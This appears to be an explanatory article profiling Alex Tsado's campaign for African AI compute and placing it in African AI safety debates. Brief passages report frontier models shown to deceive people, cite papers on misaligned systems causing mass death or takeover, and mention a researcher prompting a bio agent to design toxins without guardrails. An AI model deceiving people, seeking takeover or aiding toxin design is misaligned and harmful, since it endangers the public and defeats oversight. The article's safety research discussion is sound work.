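# Alex Tsado on Africa's place in global AI governance and AI safety

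## Who is Alex Tsado, and where has Tsado argued for Africa's inclusion?

Alexander (Alex) Tsado is a Nigerian-born engineer and entrepreneur who campaigns for Africans to build and direct artificial intelligence (AI), not only buy it. He worked for the American chipmaker Nvidia, founded the non-profit Alliance4AI, and in 2025 started Udutech, a company that supplies computing power to African users. He lives in California.

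His campaign bears on two overlapping fields, AI governance and AI safety. AI governance is the laws, standards, institutions and international talks that shape how people build and use AI. Tech Policy Press' *Another commission for global AI governance* points out that the talks alone are a crowded field: the United Nations (UN) set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2025 and announced a scientific panel on AI in February 2026. AI safety is work to prevent harm from AI systems. Some people use the term mainly for severe risks from advanced models, while others also include social harms such as discrimination. Tsado usually focuses on a narrower subject, compute, which is the processing power needed to train and run AI models. He focuses in particular on the graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that does most of that processing.

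### From Benin City to Nvidia

*Alexander Tsado*, Onyango's profile for the news service bird story agency, is the fullest account of Tsado's early life, and it relies on what Tsado told the reporter. He grew up in Benin City, in southern Nigeria, where both parents worked in healthcare. When he was 13, they hired a holiday tutor who taught him three years of mathematics in four months. He went from 23rd in a class of 50 to the top of his school. He later won a scholarship to Columbia University in New York, where he studied electrical engineering. He had built a radio set as part of his application. At Columbia he also began to read African history, which convinced him that Africans had once made the world's most important technologies. He told Onyango that his mission is "to bring Africa back to the innovation table."

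Tsado worked at Goldman Sachs and earned an MBA before joining Nvidia in 2016. Nvidia was then best known for its video game graphics chips, which are also very good for training AI models. His job was to get those chips into the data centres from which cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out computing time.

Descriptions of Tsado's job at Nvidia have become grander over time. Techpoint Africa's *Alliance4ai wants to increase AI adoption levels in Africa to meet global standards*, a feature published during the Covid period, when he still worked there, gives his title as technical product manager. He led teams that designed and launched GPUs on the big American cloud platforms and on China's Tencent. Launch Africa's *Expanding access to AI compute for the Next Billion* calls him "the engineer who built NVIDIA's GPU cloud business", but Launch Africa is an investor in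 Udutech, which Tsado founded, and so has a reason to promote him. Tsado told Onyango that the cloud business now earns Nvidia about $50 billion a year. That is his own figure, and it covers the whole business rather than his contribution to it.

### Alliance4AI

In a 2021 interview with Built in Africa, *How Alliance4AI is Using AI to Bring Prosperity to Africans Worldwide*, Tsado traced the non-profit to his time as the only African on his Nvidia team, a job he already spoke of in the past tense. Onyango dates the founding to 2019. The non-profit's full name is Alliance for Africa's Intelligence, though Tsado also calls it Alliance for AI.

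The organisation started small, with money from friends and family. Tsado told Built in Africa that he and his colleagues had identified more than seven "levers" that bring a technology ecosystem to life and chose to focus on the three they thought most important, which were governments, education and startups. The Alliance advises governments on AI policy. In May 2023, Tsado said in *Steps to building ethical and practical AI tools* that it had advised five African governments, including those of South Africa and Rwanda. To support education, it sets up student clubs. Techpoint Africa found chapters in Ghana, Rwanda and Tunisia, and by May 2021 Tsado counted six clubs and hoped for more than a hundred, training 10,000 people a year. For startups, it publishes a list of about 100 African AI companies so that investors can find them.

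TechCabal's *Nigeria's next big export isn't oil, it's AI computing power* reports that the Alliance later mobilised about $8 million worth of GPUs through philanthropic partners, for students and innovation hubs to use free or at a subsidised price.

TechCabal's directory entry *Alex Tsado* calls him co-founder of an "Alliance for Inclusive AI" and, separately, founder of Alliance4AI. BFA Global, Caribou and MSC launched a coalition called the Alliance for Inclusive AI in December 2025. TechCabal's entry does not connect Tsado to that coalition, and the shared name is not enough to assume a link.

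### Udutech and the Africa GPU Hub

In the Covid-era feature, Tsado was still recommending foreign cloud services. He told Techpoint Africa that a company that could not afford a $500,000 machine could rent one for as little as $10, and that $50,000 in cloud credits (prepaid time on a cloud company's computers) could set a startup up for success. He launched Udutech in February 2025 on a different premise, which a second profile, also titled *Alex Tsado*, sums up as the view that nobody can build a sovereign AI ecosystem on rented infrastructure.

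Udutech's main product is the Africa GPU Hub, an online platform where developers rent GPUs for less than $1 an hour. Onyango reports that it was running by June 2025, but TechCabal's interview gives an August launch date. Udutech also sells small GPU systems for under $150,000 each. They draw less than a megawatt, and a bank, telecoms operator or charity could install one. Tsado wants one in every African village. He contrasts this with the approach of Cassava Technologies, the Zimbabwean billionaire Strive Masiyiwa's firm, which plans a few very large installations. He also hopes to supply software that divides clusters like Cassava's among users. "The African AI we're building is about access, not super intelligence," he told Onyango. By that description, Udutech is not competing to build the very powerful models that worry many safety researchers.

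Launch Africa, an investor in the business, claims that it is cash-flow positive, has deployed GPUs for the World Bank, the Gates Foundation and several national governments, and operates in six African countries. *How a former Nvidia employee is ensuring Africa has access to AI*, published by AfricaNewsAnalysis on 4 December 2026, gives a more concrete example. By then the company was called Udu Technologies and its platform AGH Cloud. AfriLabs, a network of African innovation hubs, needed GPUs for AI BRIDGE, a project to reduce gender bias in the datasets behind African-language AI. International cloud companies had queues of several weeks, charged in foreign currency and stored data outside Nigeria. AGH Cloud offered GPUs inside Nigeria at a price that was reportedly about 30% lower. AfricaNewsAnalysis also reports that computing time for the training task fell from 30 days to 18 hours.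 It does not specify the hardware used in either case, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from local hosting and how much from faster chips.

### Podcasts, panels and summits

Tsado has made his case mostly to audiences interested in development, business or the African diaspora. His earliest dated appearance is on the podcast *Black Genius*, which Noir Press recorded in March 2020. According to the producers' notes, he talked about his path from Benin to Columbia, a life-changing encounter with New York police during his years at Goldman Sachs, and how Africans were using AI.

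Tsado's first documented work with the UN came in the same year. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, runs a summit and webinar series called AI for Good, which promotes using AI to meet the UN's 2030 development goals. The contents list of ITU News Magazine's *AI for sustainable development* (2020) includes an article by Tsado and Nick Bradshaw on the African AI community's plans for the summit. In mid-2020 the ITU held a webinar on African countries' AI strategies, and Noir Press announced Tsado as one of the panellists. eTrade for all's *Africa is at the AI innovation table and ‘ready for the next wave’* quotes him telling the audience, "AI happens in Africa!" Tsado was also connected to the event through Alliance4AI, which Media Update and AI Expo Africa, a co-organiser, both name as the ITU's partner, along with the AI Media Group.

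Tsado told Built in Africa in 2021 that the Alliance had "convinced" AI for Good the year before that it must have African representation, and had planned two panels as a result. The webinar may have been one of them. Onyango adds that the Alliance created the first Africa Pavilion at the summit, but gives no year and cites nobody at the ITU. Tsado recalls that UNESCO and the Rockefeller Foundation got in touch around that time to say they had not known anyone was building AI in Africa. The partnership with the ITU is well documented, but the evidence for the pavilion, and for the claim that Tsado's group changed the organisers' minds, comes from people close to the Alliance.

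Tsado's harshest language is in the Built in Africa interview, published on 17 May 2021. He said that without input from Black and brown people, AI would become "harmful and, in my view, genocidal" to them. He did not explain how. He also urged Africans and Latin Americans to start from community, regeneration and sustainability rather than copy the United States, where in his view the opportunistic use of AI was destroying democracy.

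Two years later he gave the talk that comes closest to AI safety. Goethe-Institut's *Schedule* (2023) lists it on 6 May 2023, in the opening session, on AI for the common good, of a fellowship programme that the German cultural institute closed to the public. A full transcript exists. Tsado began with bias, saying that if developers train a model on prison records without asking who goes to prison and why, it will repeat a past in which the authorities jailed too many Black people. He said the remedy depends partly on who builds AI ("If you don't want bias in AI, you have to join AI") and partly on how they build it, which he illustrated with Ahura AI, an education company he co-founded.

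Ahura's software monitors students through a webcam and alerts them when their attention drifts. Users were alarmed, and Tsado described their concerns and the company's responses. The software analyses video on the student's own laptop, so hackers have no store of recordings to steal. Employers who pay for the tool do not see which links workers click, because they might fire someone for it. Teachers see more, but mostly in aggregate, such as the share of a class that switched off a video after two minutes. To guard against misreading people from other cultures, the company employs teachers and has staff from several continents test the tool.

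Tsado then turned to the largest fears: global takeover by AI, automated warfare and discrimination against Black people. He said all three are "things that I think are happening", because people are building them. In response, he appealed to conscience, saying that people choose what to do with the tool and that he hoped his listeners would choose well. He did not address what to do if a builder chooses badly, or if a system does something its builder never chose.

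A meeting at Mozilla Fest in Kenya in September 2023 led to another podcast appearance for Tsado that November. A year later, he attended a conference in San Francisco that the UN Development Programme (UNDP) and Italy, then president of the G7 group of rich democracies, convened to build partnerships between governments and companies. The conference focused on development and industry. Its agenda followed that of the AI Hub for Sustainable Development, a joint UNDP and Italian project, and covered datasets, talent, green computing and the conditions for responsible adoption. In *Only five percent of Africa's AI talent has the compute power it needs* (2024), Tsado and Celina Lee, who runs Zindi, a network of African data scientists, write that they used the conference to press the issue of Africa's compute shortage.

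The AI Hub later chose Tsado's company Udutech, which did not yet exist at the time of the conference, for its AI Infrastructure Builder Programme. The Italian Embassy in Nairobi's *Africa's AI Builders Go Global* (2026) describes the programme as a platform that connects African infrastructure companies with governments, private firms and financiers. Since February 2025, Tsado has been selling the local GPUs he argues for, though this does not make his argument wrong.

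In April 2025 Rwanda hosted the Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali, with more than 1,000 participants. President Paul Kagame opened it with a message close to Tsado's, saying that the continent must be "an active player" in AI and not just a market, according to UNDP's *Key takeaways from the Global AI Summit on Africa*. That day, Lewis's CNN article *Africa's first 'AI factory' could be a breakthrough for the continent* quoted Tsado welcoming Cassava's plans as the "first big public commitment" of their kind. It also reported his doubts about how the company would cope with unreliable power grids. Lewis does not say that Tsado attended the summit.

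Some of Tsado's appearances have no firm date. Onyango's profile includes a photograph of him speaking at the African Futures Digital Summit. In True Africa's podcast *African AI solutions are not being talked about*, he discussed the history of Benin City, the raw materials Africa supplies to the AI industry, and what ubuntu, a southern African ethic of shared humanity, could bring to AI.

Tsado's latest recorded appearance was in Lagos on 27 October 2026, when a bird story agency reporter photographed Tsado holding up a GPU device and explaining how many developers could share it. The AfricaNewsAnalysis article that carries the picture also discusses governance, but those ideas come from Blessing Ezeobioha, a Nigerian cybersecurity analyst. Ezeobioha has drawn up a security framework for shared AI infrastructure of the kind Tsado sells, and has started an observatory to document AI incidents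 in Africa.

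## Why does Tsado think Africa is left out, and what would change that?

Tsado attributes Africa's marginal place in AI to two problems. Outsiders do not see the AI work that Africans already do, so the usual account of AI centres on Western companies. Even Africans who get noticed lack the compute to build much. He makes these points in different interviews and articles, and gives much data only for the one about compute.

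### Unseen work

Alliance4AI publishes a list, the Top 100 African AI Startups, to make these companies more visible. Tsado told Built in Africa in 2021 that Alliance4AI also passes them news from the UN, UNICEF and other organisations that want to connect with them or invest. He thinks startups have to be discovered before they can get funding.

As evidence that it works, Tsado recalls that UNESCO and the Rockefeller Foundation were surprised and got in touch. "That was when people began to pay attention," he told Onyango, who quotes nobody from either organization. Attention may not benefit the person who attracted it, either. When the Rockefeller Foundation (2025) arranged computing power for grantees in eight African countries, Cassava supplied it, not Udutech.

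There is African AI work to find, and investors have found some of it, but mostly in a few countries. TechCabal Insights' *Africa's AI Builders* covers 207 startups, 76 of them in agriculture, finance, healthcare and education. Qubit Hub's *Insights from the Africa AI Village at UNGA 80* (2025) reports that 159 African AI startups had raised a total of $803 million by June 2025. *Take the Train* (Manouan, Anagbah and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kenya, Tunisia, Egypt, South Africa and Nigeria received more than 90% of the continent's AI investment.

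The claim that the story of AI is centred on the West comes from the host's description of Tsado's November 2023 podcast appearance, but Tsado has said similar things himself. In the 2021 interview he complained that most people think AI cannot work in Africa because of poor internet connections. His counterexample was WeFarm, a Kenyan startup whose AI service answers farmers by text message and, by his count, had more than two million users. People who think of AI as a Silicon Valley product that recommends films would probably not think to look for a service like WeFarm's.

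### Who has the chips

Tsado and Lee (2024), in *Only five percent of Africa’s AI talent has the compute power*, argue that recognition and good policy will not be enough. Without compute, they write, a great digital divide will emerge "no matter how many regulations and talent Africa puts in place". Lee's company Zindi runs data science competitions, and the pair analysed how 11,000 of its members get their computing power:

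- About 1%, or 110 people, have GPUs in their own offices. They can train models as much as they like if they cover the electricity.
- Another 4%, or 440 people, pay for GPUs in the cloud, usually with credits or venture capital. Most can afford only about $1,000 a month, enough for roughly two hours a day on an A100, an Nvidia chip released in 2020.
- The other 95% use ordinary laptops or Google Colab, a free online service that limits how much they can do.

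The shortage slows trial and error, in which a developer trains a model, looks at the result, changes something and trains it again. Tsado and Lee write that a startup in a G7 country can do this every 30 minutes, while an African one may wait up to six days. That is 288 times as long, but six days is a worst case, and they do not show how they worked it out.

The 5% figure describes one group on one platform, Zindi. The platform had more than 25,000 African data scientists by 2021, and Apolitical now puts its worldwide membership above 90,000. The true share could be higher, because competition sites attract students and job seekers, who are less likely to own expensive hardware than staff at a university laboratory or an established company. It could also be lower, because people without a decent internet connection may never join Zindi.

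People without GPUs can still do useful work. Lee told Ecofin Agency about a competition Zindi ran with the Mexican government to map informal settlements from satellite images. Lee said the African entrants' models needed far less computing power than the ones used before.

Most newer figures repeat the old one. Qubit Hub credits the 5% to UNDP, which published Tsado and Lee's article as a guest post. Consultancy.africa's *Infrastructure and investment gap a major hurdle to Africa's AI revolution* (2026) takes the same number from a report by the advisory firm Axum. Tsado and Miller (2025) also use it in *Africa's AI moment*, and Robin Miller co-founded Axum. TechCabal (2026) cites its own research arm for "less than 5%", which may be a new finding or may derive from the 2024 figure.

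The evidence for the broader shortage does not depend on Zindi. Africa has 18% of the world's people but, according to ThisDay's *Despite Infrastructure Growth, Africa Accounts for Less Than 1% of Global Compute* (2026), still had less than 1% of its computing capacity in April 2026.

### Cloud credits or local machines

Donors can close some of the gap by buying cloud credits in bulk from American companies, often at a discount. Or they can install tens or hundreds of GPUs in African countries and let people use them free or at a subsidised price. Tsado and Lee prefer this second option, on-premise compute. They concede that credits are quicker to arrange, that donors see them as less risky, and that credits are "a decent approach" in some situations.

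They object to credits for several reasons. African researchers rarely get the newer GPUs and often have to wait until users in the United States have stopped work. Earlier American programmes failed to pick recipients who would actually use their credits, while strong researchers who get credits use them up in a few months. Because the machines are somewhere else, nobody in Africa learns to install and manage a cluster, or shows private investors that a local power supply can support one.

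The point about skills is the strongest, because a better contract cannot fix that problem. A donor could negotiate a better place in the queue, and choosing the right recipients is just as hard when the GPUs are in Lagos.

Tsado also argues that Africa should own GPUs. He told TechCabal that Africa should not repeat its mistake from the age of oil, when it failed to build refineries. "In the age of AI, GPUs are the refineries," he said. The comparison works only up to a point, because a country that owns GPUs can process its own data at home but still has to buy the chips from Nvidia. Manouan and colleagues point out that the US government has restricted exports of the advanced ones. Udutech hopes to buy Nigerian-designed chips within three to five years through a partnership with Chipmango, a chip-design startup, though a foreign factory would probably still have to make them.

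Foreign clouds have practical drawbacks that Tsado and Lee don't mention. Manouan and colleagues note that cloud companies usually ask for an international bank card, while only about 4% of people in sub-Saharan Africa have a credit card. Prices are in dollars, so a fall in the naira or the cedi raises the bill in local currency. In *Bridging the new digital divide*, GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, recommends providing cloud credits and donated hardware together.

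### What a million dollars buys

Tsado and Lee's main financial argument is a comparison of two ways to spend $1 million:

| | Cloud credits | On-premise GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Startups served | 10 | 15 |
| Daily use per startup | 5 hours | 10 hours |
| Duration | 2 years | 5 years |
| Total use | 36,500 hours | 273,750 hours |

On these numbers local hardware gives 7.5 times as much use for the same money. The numbers do not hold up well.

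Ten startups spending $5,000 a month on cloud computing for two years would spend $1.2 million, which is over the $1 million budget. That error makes the cloud look better in the comparison, but the hourly price makes it look worse. Paying $5,000 a month for five hours a day comes to about $33 an hour, while elsewhere the same article prices two hours a day on the same model of chip at $1,000 a month, or about $17 an hour. At the lower price, $1 million buys about 60,000 hours of cloud time, and the advantage of local hardware drops from 7.5 times to about 4.6 times.

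Both prices look too high for one A100. Manouan and colleagues put the rate for a server with eight A100s at $7 to $40 an hour, so Tsado and Lee may have given the price of a whole server as the price of one GPU. If so, their estimate for the local option is too low. Fifteen startups each using a server for ten hours a day would need at least seven servers, which would cost $1.05 million or more before electricity.

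If they meant single chips, one eight-GPU server would be enough for all 15 startups. But then the cloud price should be at most $5 an hour, and $1 million of credits would buy at least 200,000 hours. Local hardware's advantage would shrink to about a third, or disappear.

Tsado and Lee do not itemise running costs in their comparison. TechCabal's article on Udutech says that operators spend 20–30% of the cost of their GPUs each year on electricity, cooling and staff. Over five years, that adds up to 100–150% of the cost of the GPUs. A $1 million budget that had to cover both the GPUs and five years of running costs would leave only $400,000 to $500,000 for the GPUs, unless users paid some of the running costs.

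Seven of the local machines would also have to run for more than 21 hours a day, every day, for five years. Tsado and Miller themselves report that many African data centre operators have under-used racks. The chips would also age during that time. Tsado and Lee already called the A100 "old" in 2024, and Manouan and colleagues warn that some newer AI techniques run slowly or not at all on older hardware.

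The real cost per team may be higher, judging by Tsado and Lee's larger proposal. They suggest spending $15 million on clusters in several regions to serve around 100 startups or research teams for several years. That is about $150,000 per team, compared with about $67,000 in the $1 million example.

Manouan and colleagues cite the 5% figure and share the worry behind it, but they conclude that renting GPUs is generally cheaper than buying them. For a team of four researchers who need eight GPUs, they estimate that buying and running an A100 server would cost more than $500,000 over three years, largely because a specialist to maintain it costs $120,000 to $200,000 a year. Renting would cost $43,000 to $245,000 a year, or $129,000 to $735,000 over three years, so at the top rental price it could cost more than buying.

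Their example also has one small team paying for the specialist, whereas Tsado would share the cost among many startups. They deliberately leave out control, data security and dependence on a single supplier, which are a large part of why Tsado wants local machines. A shared server that is busy most of the day could well be cheaper than the cloud, but renting looks like the better choice for a small team on its own.

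### Many small systems or a few large centres

Udutech plans to spread that sharing over many sites. One of its $150,000 systems costs about as much as the cheapest eight-GPU A100 server at Manouan and colleagues' prices. Customers can combine as many systems as they want, and Tsado told Onyango that Udutech's software would link them so that people could use them from anywhere. He gave the example of an old woman who now travels ten hours to see a doctor. With a GPU box nearby, a local pharmacist could look up what she needs on a phone.

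Cassava is building on a larger scale. Qubit Hub describes a plan to spend up to $720 million, with 3,000 GPUs in South Africa first and another 12,000 in Egypt, Nigeria, Kenya and Morocco over three to four years. Manouan and colleagues give the same budget but up to 12,000 GPUs in all, while Onyango reports $150 million for five supercomputers. $720 million would buy about 4,800 of Udutech's systems, enough for many hospitals and universities but far too few for every African village to have one.

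Small AI systems are easier to power than large ones. allAfrica puts Rwanda's total generating capacity at about 406 megawatts, so one 100-megawatt AI centre would need about a quarter of it. A system that draws less than a megawatt can be installed next to a solar or geothermal plant, which avoids a wait of years for a better grid.

Large centres are better for training big models, which takes thousands of chips working closely together. Meta used 16,000 chips to train one version of its Llama 3 model. Small systems in different towns could not easily combine to do this, especially as nearly half of the internet traffic between African countries passes through exchange points outside the continent. Small systems are better suited to running finished models or adapting free ones to local languages, which is most of what Tsado says he wants.

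Local GPUs can also be expensive. The head of a price-tracking company told allAfrica that renting an H100, a newer Nvidia chip, cost about $13.55 an hour in Africa in May 2026, compared with a world average of $7.32. She blamed limited supply and expensive energy. Udutech advertises GPUs for under $1 an hour, but TechCabal does not name the chip, so the prices may not be comparable.

Other organisations are trying both models. UNDP's *Africa's AI Moment* (2025) describes small computing nodes, designed to run on renewable energy when it is available, that the agency is setting up for startups and universities. TechAfrica News (2025) reported that Lee's company, Zindi, signed a cooperation agreement with Cassava in May 2025.

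The AI Hub for Sustainable Development, which Tsado and Lee hoped would back local hardware, has so far relied heavily on machines elsewhere. According to the Italian Embassy in Nairobi, the Hub's first 130 startups used GPUs on Leonardo, a supercomputer in Italy, and cloud services from Microsoft and Amazon. One of them, Crane AI Labs, used Leonardo to process Luganda, a Ugandan language. So developers can build the kind of African AI that Tsado wants using remote compute, even if this does little to teach anyone to run a cluster.

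Tsado's diagnosis has shifted as more data centres have opened. With Miller, he now argues that the gap is "less about new data centres" than about the price of GPUs, the cost of power and the lack of organised demand. They say high prices keep customers away and leave machines idle, which in turn keeps prices high and deters investors. They propose that donors absorb early losses and subsidise GPU rental until enough people use it, with governments as large, reliable customers. They expect such a market to take five to seven years to develop.

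### A seller's argument

Three months after his article with Lee appeared, Tsado founded Udutech, a company that sells what he recommends here. His article with Miller praises Udutech for "pioneering" GPU rental, but his byline mentions only Alliance4AI. A reader who did not know his career would take this for a neutral recommendation.

Tsado's campaign began years before the company, but his preference for local hardware is more recent. He may have changed his mind about foreign clouds first and then started the business to act on it. The business is still a good reason to check his cost figures against those of people who do not sell GPUs.

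### An equal partner in what?

Tsado and Lee want Africa's talent to be "an equal partner in AI innovation", but they do not explain how a share in building AI would give Africans a say in the rules for it. A startup in Lagos could have all the GPUs it needs while officials in other countries decide which systems are safe enough to release. Tsado and Miller call for stronger governance, but mainly because rules that keep data at home would bring African data centres more customers.

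## How does Tsado's case fit the global debate on AI safety?

Tsado has said very little about AI safety itself. He came closest when he told Onyango that the African AI he is building is about "access not super intelligence". Superintelligence usually means AI that far outperforms people at almost every mental task. His next sentence was about electricity for small systems, so the remark is mainly about the size of the machines. But it also suggests that he gives useful AI for people who have none a much higher priority than the most powerful models.

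Tsado's urgency comes from his concern about poverty. If Africans remain consumers, he told Onyango, "the number of people living in poverty will double by 2050", but building infrastructure and access as China and India did could reverse that. He gave no source for the forecast, and the World Bank figures Onyango cites next cover only the past. The number of people in extreme poverty worldwide fell from about 2.3 billion in 1990 to about 831 million in 2025, mostly thanks to broad economic growth in East and South Asia. Africa's population is also growing fast, so the number of poor people could rise a lot even if AI made no difference. Tsado's forecast is therefore not reliable enough to use for planning.

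Tsado does not take a position in any of this on severe AI risks, on testing models before release, or on AI safety institutes, the public bodies that do such testing, though he may well have views on all of them. He mentioned global takeover by AI in his 2023 Goethe-Institut talk, and he includes policymakers among the 1,000 young African "AI builders" he hopes to train. But he has not said what those policymakers should do about dangerous models.

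African governments have similar priorities. For *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) read 35 speeches and statements from ten governments and the African Union (AU), plus AI strategies from thirteen countries and the AU. They rated every strategy "high" for emphasis on development. For safety, they rated six of the thirteen countries "low" and only Nigeria and Morocco "high". Governments that discussed risk usually meant disinformation, privacy, bias, cyberattacks or lost jobs, and hardly ever the concentration of power or the risks of increasingly capable models. The pattern is clear, but these are two readers' judgements of a small set of documents, and governments may do far less than their strategies promise.

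Iluobe and Selvan call the trade-off between innovation and safety "largely artificial". Their best reason is that many of the harms are already happening, so a government cannot put safety off until the country is richer. That seems right, but some trade-off remains. A ministry with one small team of AI experts must choose what the team works on, and GPU time used for safety tests is not available for training a model to spot crop disease.

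### Harms that laboratory tests miss

A practitioner in Ibadan, Nigeria, complains in *The AI safety conversation is missing 1.4 billion people* that the field is, with very few exceptions, a Western conversation. Samuel Segun and more than 20 co-authors tried to broaden it in August 2025 with a discussion paper, *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*. They identify three kinds of risk, according to *African perspectives are missing from AI safety*, Research ICT Africa's account of a webinar on the paper. The first is malicious use, such as cybercrime and election manipulation. The second is malfunction, as when a model trained mainly on European and American data fails African users. The third is wider effects on society, such as lost jobs and carbon emissions.

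Segun and colleagues also count unequal access to compute among the costs that Africans bear. Tsado's main complaint is therefore already on the African safety agenda, as one item on a long list. Their five proposals are:

- policies that put human rights first
- an African AI safety institute
- public education about AI
- an early-warning system, with tests in at least 25 African languages
- a yearly AU forum on AI safety and security

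None of these is a plan to buy GPUs, although running the language tests would require computers. The starting point is low, since only 26.8% of the states in their figures had done anything concrete about safety, accuracy or reliability.

Orembo (2026) goes further in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* and questions how safety frameworks are supposed to work. Orembo, who sits on the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy, separates model risks from deployment risks. Model risks come from what a system can do, such as deceive people or help someone make a biological weapon. Deployment risks depend on where and how people use it. For example, a credit-scoring system may exclude market traders who have no formal records, or a welfare office may automate its decisions and offer no appeal. A model could pass every laboratory test and still cause this kind of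 harm.

The usual remedies also depend on institutions outside the model. If a law makes companies publish transparency reports, a bad report has consequences only where journalists read such reports, regulators can impose fines and courts hear complaints. Orembo argues that frameworks written in rich countries take these institutions for granted, along with reliable electricity and formal labour markets that generate records.

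Local GPUs would solve only some of these problems. They could help developers build and test models in African languages, but a credit-scoring model running in Lagos can exclude traders just as easily as one running in Virginia. Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, sees a legal advantage in buying locally. At a February 2026 roundtable on safe AI for Africa, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026), he noted that domestic law can reach local companies, while suing a foreign one probably means going to Silicon Valley. This is a good argument for Tsado's side, provided the local courts work.

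Deploying AI can also lead to catastrophe. Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* that developers design most safety tests for Western conditions, and so miss ways that AI could cause severe harm in places with fragile, interdependent infrastructure. They define severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or losses worth 5% of a country's GDP. OpenAI and Anthropic set their financial thresholds at hundreds of billions of dollars. In a country with a $100 billion economy, a $5 billion loss would meet the researchers' definition, but even the loss of a whole year's output would fall below the companies' financial thresholds.

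Ireri and colleagues think African conditions are more likely to expose faults that exist everywhere than to produce uniquely African kinds of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. They reason that models used in Africa will meet situations unlike those in their training. If they are right, developers in California would themselves benefit from tests in Africa.

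### AI that other people build

Africans can choose to build for "access not super intelligence", but they have much less choice about whether the most powerful systems affect them. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) challenge Tsado's order of priorities most directly on this point in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*. They use "highly capable AI" to mean systems that do economically valuable work at or above human level. They expected such systems to be built within five to ten years, mainly in the Global North, and to have effects everywhere.

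Their economic argument bears on Tsado's comparison with China and India. Poorer countries have usually grown by selling cheap labour, first in factories and more recently in call centres and IT services. If AI does that work for less, companies can bring it back to rich countries, and poorer countries may no longer be able to grow this way. Local GPUs might help some Africans sell AI services instead, but they would not replace millions of factory jobs.

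Abungu and colleagues also expect worse wars and more durable dictatorships. They reject the idea that armed groups in poor countries will lack the computing power for AI weapons, since foreign governments already supply drones to the sides they favour, as in Sudan. A dictator with AI enforcers would have less to fear from soldiers who refuse orders. Other sections cover manipulation and the risk that misaligned systems cause mass death, possibly human extinction.

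Culture poses the most difficult problem for Tsado's case. His small systems would mostly adapt other people's models, and Abungu and colleagues argue that once developers have trained a model to treat certain answers as bad, retraining it on local data does not change its basic values. They may be too pessimistic, and they offer no experiment on how far local retraining can shift a model's values. But if they are even partly right, a Yoruba-language assistant running on a GPU in Ibadan could still give answers shaped by Californian values.

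They also don't think national rules would give much protection, because people can get around a blocked service with a virtual private network, and the computers that run it may be abroad. So they want governments to influence the technology while companies are still developing it, through expert groups focused on highly capable AI and coalitions that put pressure on AI companies and Western governments. They say too little about why those companies would listen.

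Not every African official agrees that the extreme risks deserve this attention. At the February roundtable, Thigo called research on rogue models important but put their chances of causing disaster in Africa at "nil", and said the real existential risks were threats to democracy and social harmony. He is right that those harms are more immediate. But a disaster that starts elsewhere could still reach Africa. Orembo also reports that scientists at a UN meeting in July 2026 warned that frontier models had already shown they can deceive people.

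Some of the danger could also start in Africa. Darlington Akogo of minoHealth AI, a health technology company, told the audience at the August paper's webinar that he had prompted an AI system called Moremi Bio Agent to design toxic substances without safety guardrails. Designing a poison on a computer is much easier than making and releasing it, but his experiment shows why access and safety are hard to treat separately. If Tsado succeeds in getting GPUs to thousands of new developers, most will build useful things, but someone will need to check what the others are running.

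### Would a clinic do more good?

Chinasa Okolo, a Nigerian-American AI policy researcher, objects to a different part of the case. *AI is not Africa's savior* (Okolo, 2025) criticises "technosolutionism", the belief that technology can fix social problems. At a session sponsored by Google and others at the Kigali summit in April 2025, organisers handed out a report claiming that AI is the "only way" to transform critical sectors in sub-Saharan Africa. Okolo points out that companies hoping to sell AI to African governments have a strong incentive to promote such claims, a caution that also applies to Tsado.

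At the roundtable, Okolo said that building hospitals, paying teachers and installing reliable power grids would often solve the problem better, with less money wasted on products that do not work. In Tsado's example of the old woman ten hours from a doctor, a pharmacist with a good AI system might save her the journey if she has a common illness, but she would still have to travel for surgery or for a drug the pharmacist does not stock.

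The system would also have to understand her. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example the same day at the launch of a research network, covered in Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). A pregnant woman whose waters have broken may use a local expression that translates as "thrown away water". A model that interprets the phrase literally could miss an emergency.

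Okolo and Tsado are closer on hardware than this makes them sound. Okolo recommends small language models, edge computing (running AI on or near the user's device) and quantisation (storing a model's numbers less precisely so that it runs on cheaper machines). She also accepts that money spent on AI could bring better electricity, internet access and education, even if the current enthusiasm fades. But she wants governments to ask whether they need AI at all before they buy it.

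Tsado has not published a reply to Okolo, but his other arguments suggest he could answer that local models and local safety tests also need compute. Jonathan Shock, a mathematician at the University of Cape Town who works with Ireri and Abungu, gave this some support at the roundtable when he announced the African Compute Initiative. It will add GPUs and a cloud platform to the university's computing centre and open them to researchers elsewhere in Africa. The plan is close to what Tsado recommends, and Shock has no commercial interest in selling GPUs.

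The reply has limits. A researcher can test ChatGPT in Hausa from a laptop, because the model runs on OpenAI's computers, and would need GPUs mainly to build small models or to study ones that anyone can download. Testing the most powerful models before their release requires permission. Orembo notes that even the existing safety institutes get it through voluntary arrangements with the companies, and GPUs in Nairobi would not by themselves get Kenya the same permission.

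### Seats, institutions and chips

So far, diplomacy has brought Africans the most visible gains:

- Kenya belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes. Thigo says it is the only member from the Global South.
- Okolo, who read nearly every application for the UN's new scientific panel on AI, recalled that about eight Africans won places. She had expected four or five.
- Africans took eight seats on the AI for Good Global Commission in July 2026, with Rwanda's President Paul Kagame as co-chair, according to Whitehead (2026), in *Africa Takes Eight Seats on New AI for Good Global Commission*.

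A seat lets a country speak, but not set the agenda. The safety session at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva that month, was about making national frameworks compatible. By Orembo's account, this left little room to discuss what counts as a safety problem. A Pakistani delegate objected that a small group of countries and companies writes the standards, and a South African speaker demanded frameworks that fit developing countries.

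The scientific panel's preliminary report was more encouraging. The panel concluded that AI risks fall disproportionately on the Global South, partly because of weak local infrastructure and dependence on foreign technology. It also cited cases of machine translation turning the word "antibiotics" into "insecticides". African concerns have reached a UN document, though it is hard to tell how much the panel's African members influenced this.

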